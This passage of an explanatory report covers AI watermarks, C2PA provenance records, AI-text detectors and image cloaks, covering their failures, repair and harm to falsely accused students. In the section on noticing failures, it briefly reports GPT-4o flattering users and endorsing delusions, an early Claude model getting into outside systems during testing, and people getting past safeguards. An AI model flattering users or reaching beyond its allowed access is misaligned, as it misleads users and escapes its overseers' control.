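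SynthID is more sophisticated than this, but it also uses an encoder and a decoder. *SynthID-Image* (2025), an account of how Google's image watermark works, explains that the encoder marks a picture after the generator has made it, so the method suits any generator. This probably helps to explain why other companies could adopt it. The designers also had to decide how high a score counts as a detection and when the detector should decline to answer.

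### How a provenance record works

Content Credentials follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the standard ties each record to its file cryptographically.

The software that makes the provenance record calculates a fingerprint of the file, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file. It puts the fingerprint in the record and signs the record with a secret key, which a certificate links to a company. A checker recalculates the fingerprint and tests the signature. If someone has changed the file without adding a new signed entry, the fingerprints don't match and the checker reports a problem.

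A provenance record can contain much more than a watermark, including the tool, the date and a list of edits. It is also much easier to lose, because software can remove it without changing the picture. A record does not imply that AI made the file. Leica released a camera in October 2023 that attaches one to ordinary photographs, so a user has to read the record's contents.

### A mark found

OpenAI's public checker accepts images, audio files and PDFs. It reports finding a C2PA record, a SynthID watermark or no supported signal. When OpenAI previewed the tool in May 2026, it said the tool would help people check whether an image "was generated" with its products. The current page instead refers to content "processed by OpenAI tools".

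The new wording is more accurate. Suppose a photographer uploads a real picture of a flood and asks ChatGPT to brighten the sky. The edited picture carries the mark, although the flood happened. According to OpenAI's help page, a signal doesn't show whether the company's tools generated the content, how much they edited it, whether it is accurate, or who made it.

OpenAI also lets developers build the check into their own software. Its instructions for developers describe a separate result for each signal and no overall verdict. The result for a C2PA record includes whether the record counts as trusted. A picture editor who gets a positive result knows that an AI tool handled the file, but still has to find out what the tool did. A surviving C2PA record may list the edits. If it doesn't, or if no record survives, the editor needs the original file or the photographer's account.

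### No mark found

An example with invented figures shows how little a negative result tells a user about a picture.

Suppose a tool checks 2,000 images, half of them AI-made and half real photographs. If 30% of the AI-made images carry a mark that the tool can read, and it detects 95% of those marks, it finds 285 of the 1,000 AI-made images and misses 715. If it never flags a real photograph, 1,715 images get a negative result. An image with a negative result then has about a 42% chance of being AI-made (715 of 1,715), compared with 50% before the check.

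Detecting marks more accurately would barely lower the figure. With perfect detection, it would be 41%. It would fall to 13% if 90% of the AI-made images had a readable mark, even if the tool still detected only 95% of those. So the number of generators a checker covers matters much more to a user than its accuracy on marked files.

Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, tested ten popular AI tools in September 2026 by asking each for a realistic picture and video of a person walking down a street. They got 17 files because some tools couldn't make both. Fifteen files had some machine-readable signal, but only Gemini, OpenAI and Runway used SynthID. Kling and HappyHorse, two video generators, added ordinary metadata and a visible logo, and Luma added only a logo.

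A checker that looks for one company's marks would therefore have missed most of these tools. If each of the ten made a tenth of all AI images, OpenAI's checker could recognise the output of only one. With the same 95% detection rate, a negative result would lower the chance that an image is AI-generated from 50% to about 48%. Google's detector covers more because it also reads marks from partners such as OpenAI. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) lists ElevenLabs as another partner.

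Even one company's coverage can have gaps. OpenAI doesn't mark the output of some older models that it plans to retire soon, including two image models that developers could still use. Coverage of its models on Microsoft's Azure cloud service also varies.

Readable marks are probably even less common among AI-made images used to deceive, because someone faking evidence, unlike someone making a joke picture, has a reason to avoid generators that add them. If only 5% of the AI-made images in such a group had a readable mark, a negative result would lower the chance that an image was AI-made only from 50% to 49%.

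Marks can also disappear during ordinary use. OpenAI says heavy cropping or compression can make its image watermark undetectable, and tells developers that even screenshots and conversion to JPEG may make signals harder to detect. Pleimling and colleagues found that general-purpose image editors can weaken watermarks too.

A text watermark survives copying and pasting because it consists of the words themselves. Light editing should leave much of it intact. Kirchenbauer and colleagues considered an idealised 1,000-token text in which every token was green. Even if an editor who knew the lists changed 200 tokens in the most damaging way, z would still be about 6.3. A real text starts with fewer green tokens, so it can withstand fewer such changes. Both Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledge that thorough rewriting can remove the mark, and OpenAI says the same of translation.

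### A record missing

A missing provenance record is even weaker evidence than a negative watermark check. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that screenshots, conversion and most uploads remove records, so a picture from social media has usually lost any record it had.

Rijsbosch and colleagues checked this by posting their 17 files on social media and downloading them again where they could. Most of the original signals were gone, except those that OpenAI's and Google's tools detect. This is encouraging evidence that SynthID survives platforms' processing of uploads, though it comes from only a handful of files. Only TikTok consistently recorded its own AI label in the downloaded file.

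A platform could read a file's record before deleting it and show users a label instead. Rijsbosch and colleagues waited 24 hours after each upload to see whether a label appeared.

| Platform | AI files labelled | Examples without a label |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14 of 17 | Kling picture and video |
| TikTok | 10 of 17 | OpenAI picture and video |
| X | 7 of 17 | Meta AI picture, Adobe picture and video |
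| YouTube (videos only) | 5 of 8 | OpenAI and Grok videos |

The platforms labelled 36 of the 59 uploads (61%). OpenAI's files carried C2PA data, which TikTok and YouTube both say they look for, but neither platform labelled the OpenAI video. Instagram and YouTube also put some labels in the post's description, where users can overlook them.

The results were better than in an earlier 2026 audit that Rijsbosch and colleagues cite, in which YouTube labelled about half of the AI uploads, TikTok a third and Instagram 14%. The two audits used different generators, which may explain some of the apparent improvement. Both used files straight from the generator, whereas posts in circulation may already have lost their signals because people often download a picture from one platform and post it on another.

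To see what users encounter, the researchers also collected 10,722 posts, mostly by searching for words such as "flood" and "war". Experts checked 500 of them for deepfakes, defined as generated or manipulated pictures and videos that a viewer could mistake for real ones. Platforms had labeled only 33% of the deepfakes the experts identified in posts on sensitive topics, and the median number of views was 160,000. The experts counted a post as AI-made or manipulated only if they could see clear signs of it, so the study doesn't measure how often platforms label the most convincing fakes.

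### A mark forged or copied

Someone may also have added the mark to deceive people. They might want to make a real photograph look AI-made, so that the person in it can dismiss it as fake, or to make a fake look as if it came from a trusted source.

*An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025), a survey of research on these models, reports that attackers can work out how certain text watermarks operate and then forge them. It cites work from a group that includes Martin Vechev of ETH Zurich, now one of the outside researchers testing textGrain. The finding doesn't show that anyone can forge textGrain or Claude's watermark, but it does mean that the figure of 3 in 100,000 applies only to accidental matches. The calculation assumes that the writer doesn't know the lists, and a forger may have worked them out.

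Copying a provenance record from one file to another should fail, because the fingerprint in the record won't match the new file. But a valid signature only shows who signed a statement, and the statement may be false or misleading. For example, a camera's signature covers whatever was in front of the lens, which could have been a screen.

In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) report what they describe as the first comprehensive independent security analysis of C2PA. They concluded that the current specifications don't achieve their stated security goals. They consider the idea promising but advise against relying on it yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. This is a serious limitation because a trustworthy record would be especially useful in newsrooms.

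A checker displays forged and genuine marks in the same way, so a user can't tell them apart from the result. If a positive result is surprising, or if someone benefits from it, the user needs evidence from outside the file, such as another photograph of the same event or an earlier copy of the picture.

### Deepfake checkers that use no watermark

Other checkers look for traces that generation leaves in the picture or sound, so in principle they can catch a fake that never had a mark. Like AI-text detectors, they may miss the output of a new generator because it leaves different traces. On Deepfake-Eval-2024, a test collection of fakes that circulated online in 2024, open-source detectors scored 50% lower on video, 48% lower on audio and 45% lower on images than on older test sets. The scores use a standard measure of how well a detector separates real from fake. Commercial detectors did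 better but didn't match human forensic analysts. These results are two years old, and both generators and detectors have changed since, so they are a poor guide to the accuracy of a particular product today. As of 2026, the EU's code of practice on marking AI content leaves such detection optional because it isn't yet mature enough to meet the law's quality requirements, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. A checker's percentage is therefore a reason to investigate further, as is an AI-text detector's flag on an essay.

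### What the law requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide AI generators to mark their output so that software can detect it. The rule covers text, images, audio and video, and the marking must be as effective and robust as is technically feasible. The rule took effect on 2 August 2026, but an amendment in *AI Act Documents* gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026. It now applies to both old and new systems. The September audit took place during this transition, and some generators may have improved their marking since.

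*Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out how companies can comply. It asks them to mark most images, audio and video with both a signed record and a hidden watermark. Plain text needs only a watermark because it can't carry a record, and text of up to 200 tokens, or about 150 words, needs no mark. According to *The Watermarking Era* (Uuk, 2026), Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, told Euractiv that watermarking harms quality only in very short texts. Watermarks are also hard to detect in such texts, as the 40-token example shows.

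The code also requires signatories to provide a way to detect their marks, usually free of charge. Smaller companies may charge if running the detector is expensive. Signatories may limit text detection to verified experts because text watermarks are less reliable. This is consistent with OpenAI's restriction.

Signing the code is voluntary, but the Act applies either way. By 18 November 2026, the European Commission (2026) had listed 103 signatories to the section on marking, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Neither xAI, which makes Grok, nor Midjourney was on the list. Companies that aren't listed may still mark their output. Grok's files in the September audit, for example, contained valid C2PA records.

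Article 50(4) separately requires people who make deepfakes with AI to disclose this visibly. It exempts individuals acting in a purely personal capacity, which could cover a large share of the people who post on social media. Platforms fall under another EU law, the Digital Services Act, which lists labelling as one way to reduce serious risks but doesn't strictly require it.

California's AI Transparency Act (SB 942) also took effect in August 2026, as the law firm Barnes & Thornburg noted at the time. It requires companies whose generators have more than a million monthly users to put a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio their systems make, and to offer the public a free tool that detects it. The Act doesn't cover text, so it doesn't require companies to give Californian teachers a tool for checking essays.

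A 2025 amendment, AB 853, extends the Californian rules to platforms and cameras. From 1 January 2027, large platforms must check uploads for standard provenance data, let users inspect it, and not knowingly remove it where keeping it is technically feasible. If platforms comply, a missing record should become somewhat more informative, at least for files from a generator or camera that attaches one. From 1 January 2028, camera makers must offer the option of a provenance record on new devices sold in the state.

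## Finding out who can notice and repair a failure

When one of these tools fails, the damage depends partly on whether someone notices the failure and then repairs it. Even then, the repair may come too late for people who have already used the tool.

AI companies also run protections on their own services, such as filters that check chatbot requests and answers for dangerous content. These company-side safeguards fail too, but usually on systems the company can inspect. The table compares these safeguards with the public tools. A hosted model runs on the company's computers, so people use it over the internet instead of downloading it.

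| Question | Cloak | AI-text detector | Watermark detector | Filter on a hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can see that it failed? | The person who trained a model on the picture | Often only the writer | Someone who knows where the file came from | The company, if it keeps records and reads them |
| How soon? | Possibly never | During an appeal, or never | When other evidence turns up, or never | Within days or months |
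| Who can repair it? | The maker, for new copies only | The company | The detector's maker, sometimes with help from others | The company |
| Does the repair reach past uses? | No | Only if someone checks the essay again | Yes, if the file still has a mark and someone checks it again | No, but it covers every later request |
| Who is told? | People who follow the maker's news | Schools, more often than students | Sometimes registered users, rarely viewers | Whoever the company decides to tell |

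### Why the answers differ

A cloak fails on a stranger's computer. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues point out that people who cloak photos of their faces probably can't access the recogniser, so they don't know whether the cloak worked. The team behind Glaze, a cloak for artwork, doesn't know either, because the desktop version works offline and contacts the University of Chicago only to check for updates. This keeps artists' work private, but it prevents the team from finding out which pictures have an old cloak and warning their owners.

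A text detector runs on its maker's server, so the maker can update it for every school at once, but old results stay as they were. Turnitin's *AI writing detection model*, a page of release notes, says that a February 2026 update didn't change earlier reports and that a teacher must resubmit an essay to get a new score. The report looks the same after the update, so a teacher has little reason to resubmit. University of Bristol's *Turnitin AI writing reports update* (2025) warned staff that an update between a student's draft and final version may itself change the score.

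In December 2023, a bug led Turnitin's detector to score texts below its 300-word minimum. The company fixed the bug after nine days and said in a published note that those scores were likely to be less accurate. It did not mention withdrawing them in the note. Students might not have known about the scores. At Bristol, for example, only instructors can see the column of AI scores in the assignment inbox.

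Watermark and provenance checks are different because the checker produces a new result each time someone uploads a file. A better detector can therefore find a mark in an old picture if the mark is still there. A company can also cancel the certificate behind the signature on its provenance records, which withdraws its support for records it has already issued.

In 2025, Nikon tried to repair a failure in its system for signing photographs. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) describes how the photographer Adam Horshack got a Nikon camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a plane. Nikon had already suspended the signing service. It cancelled the certificates and emailed registered users that their pictures' credentials were no longer valid. But the available checking tools didn't look for cancelled certificates by default, so they still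 accepted the picture. In their audit, Golaszewski and colleagues found the same weakness even in checkers that conformed to the standard. Nikon couldn't complete the repair without the people who maintain those checkers.

An AI company has more control over a filter on its own service. Anthropic lists real-time filters, later monitoring and a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding weaknesses. Users may still not know what a filter is doing. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, one filter passed certain requests to another model without notifying the user. According to Tech Jack Solutions, Anthropic disclosed this only in the system card, a technical document about the model. Two days later, Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible.

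According to LeoDex's *Anthropic Reverses Secret Claude Safeguard After AI Community Backlash*, the company says that change means the filter has to catch more harmless requests to remain effective, because people can get around a visible filter more easily. But users can at least see when the filter has caught them, and complain if it was wrong.

### A flattering chatbot and a copied portfolio

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the model began to flatter people and agree with them too readily. This case shows how a company can find and repair a fault in a hosted model, although the update wasn't a safeguard.

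The GPT-4o case can be compared with an invented one, in which an illustrator named Ines cloaks 18 pictures with Glaze 1.1 and posts them in March 2024. A stranger saves them in April. The dates for GPT-4o come mainly from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

| | GPT-4o | Ines's pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Failure begins | 24–25 April 2025, as OpenAI releases the update | March 2024, since the tools for removing the cloak already exist |
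| First sign | By Sunday 27 April, from users' feedback and internal data | June 2024, if she hears that researchers have defeated the cloak |
| First repair | Late on 27 April, OpenAI changes the model's standing instructions | Glaze 2.1 comes out, and she replaces the pictures on her site |
| Full repair | 28–29 April, OpenAI restores the earlier version | None for the stranger's copies |
| Explanation | OpenAI publishes one on 29 April and a longer one on 2 May | Glaze's makers explain the problem in general, but nobody can tell her about her own pictures |

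OpenAI's tests before the release had missed the problem. The update did well on automatic tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. OpenAI also thinks training on users' thumbs-up ratings may have contributed to the flattery.

Users could spot the problem because they were reading the answers. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of the two explanations, OpenAI said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and thanked those who had spoken up. Ordinary use had served as a very large test. It was imperfect because people who enjoyed the flattery had no reason to complain, but it could work as long as enough people recognised the problem.

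OpenAI could then replace the model without asking users to do anything. The Decoder (2025) reported that free users got the earlier version first and paying users were due to get it later on 29 April. VentureBeat (2025) wrote that the replaced model had supported outright delusions and destructive ideas. Restoring the earlier version ended the failure, but anyone who had already acted on such an answer still had to deal with the consequences.

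The stranger can train a model on Ines's pictures in 2025 or 2030. If he sells the results privately, Ines may lose commissions without learning why.

### How a tool keeps its reputation

An artist who cloaks her pictures gets little feedback and can easily misread it. If nobody imitates her for a year, the cloak may have worked, or nobody may have tried. If she finds an imitation, the cloak may have failed, or the imitator may have used old pictures that had no cloak.

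A teacher gets more feedback, but it is misleading. Suppose a detector flags ten essays, and AI wrote seven of them. Six of those seven students admit it when asked. The seventh denies it, and so do the three honest students. The teacher has six confirmed successes and no confirmed mistakes, although three of the ten flags were wrong. She can't learn much from the four denials, because the dishonest student says the same thing as the honest ones. She also doesn't hear about AI-written essays that the detector missed, unless a student confesses or someone reports them.

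A tool can therefore keep a good reputation after it stops working. When BGR recommended Fawkes in 2026, it warned about newer systems but also repeated the developers' original statement that the tool was "100% effective" against three leading recognition services. Readers had no recent test to compare with that figure.

Outsiders could send photos to Microsoft's service and see the results, so Fawkes's makers were able to notice in 2021 that it had begun to resist their cloaks. They couldn't explain the change, and NDTV quotes Emily Wenger as saying, "We don't know what happened." They couldn't have run the same test on a private database that outsiders can't search.

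### Whether noticing or replacing matters more

The contrast between public tools and company-side safeguards is weaker for models that people can download, because a safeguard trained into such a model goes with it. The company can release a better version, but it can't make people delete the old one. Paul Roetzer made this point in a comment published by Marketing AI Institute, saying that OpenAI couldn't have rolled back GPT-4o if the model had been open source. Anyone can test a downloaded model, though, so outsiders may find its failures faster than those of a hosted filter.

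Companies also miss failures in their own systems. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that the filters were off for those chats between May 2025 and April 2026. According to Darth Sahara (2026), in *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия*, an article on a Russian technology site, a setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging. Anthropic could have turned the filters back on at any time, but for 11 months it didn't know they were off.

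Good records help a company find past failures only if someone searches them. During a test in January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 got into outside computer systems because Anthropic had connected it to the internet by mistake. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* says the company didn't discover this until August. Filters can also miss misuse even when they are working. *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge* (Millar, 2026) cites a September 2026 report in which Anthropic described people repeatedly getting past its safeguards, including for cyberattacks.

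A failure is visible if someone who could act on it can see it. A tool is revocable if someone can withdraw or replace every copy still in use. A failure in a revocable tool lasts as long as it takes to notice and then repair. The GPT-4o failure took about three days to notice and about two to repair, while the failure with the contractor chats took 11 months to notice. Both systems were revocable, so the difference came mostly from visibility.

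The main obstacle to repairing text detectors is also that their failures are hard to notice. Turnitin can change its detector at any time, but it first has to learn which kinds of essay the detector gets wrong, and teachers rarely know whether a student or an AI wrote an essay. A school can also reopen an old case, though the accused student may have left by then.

Once someone has copied a cloaked picture, revocability matters more than visibility because, as in the dynamic game, the artist can't change the copy even if she learns that the cloak has failed. Visibility still matters for pictures she hasn't posted, because she could keep her best work offline if she knew that the current cloak was weak.

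Some failures of watermark detectors are hard to repair, and others are hard to notice. The pug picture was a very visible failure, but it was hard to repair because every checker had to stop trusting the camera's certificate. When a detector misses a fake that never had a watermark, neither the user nor the company gets any sign that it has done so.

### Where feedback could come from

Artists could mark their pictures to help them detect whether an image generator was trained on them. In *SpectralCanary*, Ho, Satheesh and colleagues (2026) blended a faint copy of one secret image into every picture in a collection. Traces of the secret image tend to appear in the output of a generator trained on that collection. The owner can generate pictures with a suspect model and use software to check them for those traces.

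The researchers tested this in eight settings, using two generators and several ways of preparing the training pictures. With 30 pictures from each suspect model, the software correctly identified whether the model had trained on the marked collection 94.8% of the time on average. Its accuracy was 58.5% in the worst setting, not much better than guessing, and 100% when another AI model had redrawn all the training pictures. The last result is encouraging because some methods for removing cloaks also redraw pictures.

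An artist who wants to accuse somebody needs to know how often such a test would give a false alarm. *SpectralCanary* estimates this by comparing the suspect model with similar models that weren't trained on the marked pictures. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) explain in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that this is hard with a large commercial model, because outsiders can't retrain it without the artist's pictures to see how it would have behaved.

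Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by choosing the decoy at random. Suppose Ines prepares 1,000 possible marks, draws one by lot and adds it to her pictures before posting them. Later, she ranks all 1,000 by how strongly the suspect model favours them. If the model never trained on her pictures, its preferences have nothing to do with the draw. The chance that her mark lands in the top k is then at most:

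false positive rate ≤ k / 1,000

If her mark comes first, k is 1 and the chance of a false alarm is at most 1 in 1,000. She needs access to the model and a way to measure its preferences, which a company may not offer. A decoy reveals only that someone used her pictures. To find out whether the cloak failed, she still has to judge whether the model can imitate her style.

For text detectors, a test set of essays by known authors would be more useful. The University of Southern California submitted a few sample papers to Turnitin's new detector in April 2023 and soon found errors (USC, 2023). A few papers can show that a detector makes mistakes, but not how often. A school could keep 300 student essays from before ChatGPT and rerun them through the detector after each update. If the detector wrongly flagged 3 of them before an update and 15 afterwards, the school would know that something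 had gone wrong, even though the reports looked the same.

Public test sets would let outsiders compare tools, but companies could train their detectors on them. An independent group could keep some of the test essays secret and publish the results. It could also retest pictures cloaked with each old version of an art cloak whenever a new removal method appears, so artists would know when their older pictures had become easier to copy.

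Audits can find problems that no user would notice. After Golaszewski and colleagues examined the C2PA standard, a new version of the standard and Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone included some of their suggestions. The standard's own certification programme gave much weaker feedback because it approved products without a technical review. A school or newsroom that sees a certificate should therefore ask what testing, if any, was done.

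Incident registers list failures that somebody has already found. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) is an entry in one such register, with an AI-written summary and an explanation of why the case counts as an incident. The summary covers breaches at three organisations between April and July 2026 but omits the January breach that Anthropic took seven months to find.

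Schools could keep a similar register of accusations that they later overturned, recording the detector, its version and the kind of assignment. If many of these accusations involved lab reports, for example, the detector's maker would know to examine how it handles them. The register would still leave out innocent students who never appealed or couldn't prove their innocence.

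## Identifying who bears the harm

A failed image cloak usually harms the person who chose to use it, but an AI-text detector that wrongly flags an essay harms a student, even though someone else chose the detector. The table lists four parties for each tool.

| Tool | Who chooses it | Who faces exposure or judgement | Who gains when it works | Who pays when it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art cloak | The artist | The artist | The artist | The artist |
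| Face cloak | The person who posts the photos | The same person | The same person | The same person |
| AI-text detector | A school district, university or teacher | The student | The school, and students who do their own work | After a false flag, the accused student. After a miss, classmates who did their own work |
| Watermark or provenance checker | A reader or editor | Whoever supplied the file or appears in it | The reader, and anyone a fake would have hurt | After a miss, the reader and anyone the fake depicts. After a misread mark, an honest photographer |

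An artist who learns that a cloak is weak can stop relying on it, but a student can't make a teacher stop using a detector. NPR's *Teachers are using software to see if students used AI* (2025) describes Ailsa Ostovitz, a 17-year-old in Maryland who was accused of using AI on three assignments in two classes. One teacher sent her a screenshot in which a detector put the probability that she had used AI at 30.76%, which even at face value means she probably hadn't. School districts from Utah to Ohio to Alabama spend thousands of dollars on such tools, according to WBHM, a radio station that carried the story.

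### Which writers get more false flags

A detector with a low average error rate can still make most of its errors on one group of people. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, April 2023) is the best-known evidence. It tested seven detectors on two small sets of human writing. One was 91 essays for TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers, taken from a Chinese educational forum. The other was 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays and almost none of the American ones.

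Liang and colleagues blamed the detectors' reliance on perplexity. People writing in a second language tend to use fewer different words and simpler sentences, which makes their text more predictable. The researchers also studied 1,574 papers accepted by the AI conference ICLR in 2023 and found that authors based in countries where English isn't the native language wrote more predictable abstracts, even after adjusting for reviewers' ratings.

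The test showed that popular detectors could fail very badly on second-language writing. It couldn't show how much of the gap came from the writers' first language, because the two sets of essays also differed in the task and probably in the writers' ages. The test is more than three years old, and the best commercial detectors now produce far fewer false positives overall.

Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues (2025) made a fairer comparison in *Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection*. They ran 16 publicly available detectors on 41,743 persuasive essays by American students in grades 6 to 12, including 10,664 by students still learning English. Most of the detectors flagged the English learners more often, but usually by a small margin. Only four showed an effect that was both statistically reliable and large enough to meet the researchers' standard for a meaningful difference.

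That analysis adjusted for the length and perplexity of each essay. Adjusting for length makes sense, because short essays are harder to judge. The perplexity adjustment is more questionable, because if English learners get more false flags due to their predictable writing, it removes part of the effect the researchers were looking for.

The extra flags fell mainly on English learners who weren't white. Seven detectors flagged their essays significantly more often than other students' essays, while only one flagged white English learners' essays significantly more often. Sample size may explain part of this contrast, since the collection had 9,443 essays by nonwhite English learners and 1,221 by white English learners, and a real difference is harder to detect in a small sample. The other results don't follow a simple pattern of disadvantage. Most detectors flagged Asian and Pacific Islander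 students more often but Black students less often, and most flagged students from better-off families more often than poorer ones.

More accurate detectors tended to be fairer. Desklib, the most accurate of the 16, had a gap of 0.001 between English learners and other students. The gap was 0.18 for one version of DeTeCtive, which did no better than chance at telling human essays from AI ones. Stowe and colleagues also asked three people to judge a sample of essays and found no significant bias. But those people were right only 45–53% of the time, and people who guess tend to treat every group alike.

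Hao, who works for the testing organisation ETS, argues that people overreacted to the 2023 result. He cites two 2024 studies he co-wrote, which used a large dataset to show that carefully developed detectors need not be biased against second-language writers. Those studies concerned a large-scale writing test, where everyone answers the same few questions under the same conditions and detector builders have plenty of genuine answers to learn from. They therefore show that a fair detector is possible, but not that a general-purpose detector is fair to a student writing a lab report at home.

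Companies that sell general-purpose detectors have published reassuring tests of their own products. GPTZero reports that its version 5.0 wrongly flagged none of 10,402 school essays, including 914 by English learners and 1,172 by students with disabilities. With samples of that size, its true error rate for either group could still be about 0.3%. The essays also came from a public collection, which a company could have used in training. Turnitin found no significant bias against second-language writers in texts above its minimum length. Evidence about writing in languages other than English is thinner. For example, *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) reports near-zero false-positive rates for language models used as detectors, but these rates cover only English documents.

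### One manuscript before and after editing

Groups of writers are hard to compare because they usually write about different things. *Style as a Confound*, published in August 2026, avoids this problem by comparing two versions of each document. The researchers took 135,389 manuscripts by non-native English speakers from the records of Wordvice, an editing company that employs one of them. They ran each original and the version corrected by a native-speaking editor through 13 detectors. The table gives results for six detectors on manuscripts from 2018 to 2022. Nearly all of these manuscripts predate ChatGPT, so practically every flag was false.

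| Detector | Flagged before editing | Flagged after editing |
|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | 100% | 100% |
| RoBERTa | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| LastDE+ | 19.9% | 27.3% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The author and the content stayed the same, so the changes in the table come from the editing. A native speaker's corrections reduced false flags for MAGE but increased them for Fast-DetectGPT and LastDE+, so awkward second-language phrasing probably isn't the general cause of false flags. A student who pays for editing to look less suspicious could therefore look more suspicious, and has no way of knowing which effect to expect.

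The study can't show whether detectors flag non-native writers more often than native ones, because it included no manuscripts by native speakers. It also tested no commercial detectors. The researchers converted every detector's score to a common scale and applied one fixed threshold, which may explain some of the extreme rates, because a detector that flags everything at one threshold might do better at another.

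### Autistic writers and other possible explanations

Some autistic students and academics have said that people and detectors mistake their writing for AI. In *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, Chambers and Kelley (2026) ran a detector on about 60,000 Reddit posts, comparing posts in forums for autistic people with similar personal posts in general forums. The detector flagged 1.9% of the posts from autism forums and 1.5% of those from general forums. When the researchers cut about 33,000 of the longer posts to exactly 300 words, the figures were 1.7% and 1.2%. After they adjusted for other features of the text, the odds of a flag were about 50% higher for the autism forums.

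The relative difference is large, but it amounts to only about five extra flags per 1,000 posts. The study used a single detector, which OpenAI released in 2019 to recognise text from GPT-2, so the result may not apply to the detectors a school would buy today. Chambers and Kelley also had to guess who was autistic from where people posted. Some people in the general forums are autistic too, which could make the measured gap smaller than the real one. Perplexity doesn't seem to explain the gap, because the posts in the autism forums were no more predictable than the others.

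The circumstances in which people write may matter as much as who they are. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of Russian texts, criticises earlier research because it looked for unfairness only in writers' traits, such as first language or dialect. The TOEFL essays in the 2023 test, for instance, were written in an exam, where native speakers might also write more predictably.

Unfairness can also come from the people who use a detector. Chambers and Kelley cite a 2023 survey in which 10% of American teenagers said someone had falsely accused them of using AI. Black teenagers reported this twice as often as white and Latino teenagers. Yet most detectors in Stowe and colleagues' test were less likely to flag Black students' writing. These results may differ because teachers check some students' work more often than others', though the survey also relied on teenagers' own accounts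 and may have involved different detectors. Even a detector with equal error rates across groups would produce more false accusations against the students whose work teachers check most.

Text watermarks avoid one of these problems. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) explains that the false-positive rate of a watermark test shouldn't depend on how the person writes. Second-language writers may still test positive more often, because a student who drafts an essay in Korean and has a chatbot translate it will hand in watermarked text. Karr and colleagues raise the same concern about ordinary detectors. In these cases the tool correctly detects AI wording, and the harm comes from a teacher who concludes that AI also supplied the ideas.

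### What an accusation costs

The Australian Catholic University (ACU) recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged academic misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI, according to internal documents seen by the Australian broadcaster ABC. Bergin (2025) reported the figures in *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* and interviewed several students whom the university had cleared. ACU called the figures "substantially overstated". It said it had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals, and that roughly half of the confirmed breaches involved AI.

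Outsiders can't work out from these figures how many students ACU wrongly accused, and ACU wouldn't say. A quarter of 6,000 referrals would be 1,500 dismissals, but ACU disputes the total, some referrals had nothing to do with AI, and one student can have several. A dismissal may also mean only that the evidence was weak. The summary above the republished article refers to "about 6000 students" instead of cases, which the documents don't support.

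A nursing student named Madeleine waited six months for ACU to clear her. Her transcript read "results withheld" while she applied for graduate jobs, and she believes this is partly why she missed out on a place. A report marked 84% of a paramedic student's essay as AI-written. When he asked for further evidence, the university sent him the same essay without the highlighting. ABC also saw emails in which staff asked students for their notes and internet search histories. ACU says it no longer asks for these.

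ACU and ABC disagree about the detector's role. ACU says it immediately dismissed any case in which Turnitin's score was the only evidence. ABC's documents indicate that staff regularly relied on the score alone. Both could be true if staff accused students because of a score and the university later dropped the cases, but the students would still have gone through months of investigation. ACU stopped using the detector in March 2025, more than a year after learning of its problems.

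Curtis and White (2026) tried to measure the distress in *New research shows students experience extreme anxiety when accused of academic misconduct*. They asked 771 students at two Australian universities whether they had ever faced a formal investigation, and 22 had. More than half of the 22 reported extremely severe anxiety during the investigation, a level found in the top 2% of the general population. Only three had normal scores for depression, anxiety and stress. The sample is tiny and covers all kinds of misconduct, including cases where the student was guilty, but it suggests that an investigation can do serious harm before anyone reaches a verdict.

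AI-text detectors also harm students who are never accused. In 2024, Bloomberg interviewed a dozen students and 11 teachers across the United States and found that undergraduates were spending time on ways to prove they had written their own work. Some were afraid to use ordinary grammar checkers.

### What the court decided in Newby v. Adelphi

In January 2026, a New York judge annulled a university's finding that a student had used AI to write an essay. The judge never decided whether the AI detector had failed, although the opinion, *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (Marber, 2026), has become a standard example of detector failure.

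Orion Newby, who has autism, entered Adelphi University in August 2024 through a support programme for students with autism and similar conditions. In November he handed in a history essay written with help from one of the programme's tutors. Turnitin gave it an AI score of 100%, and his professor gave it a zero and reported him. Newby denied using AI to write it. His parents ran the essay through two other detectors, Grammarly's and ZeroGPT, and he told the university that both had put the chance of AI authorship at 0%.

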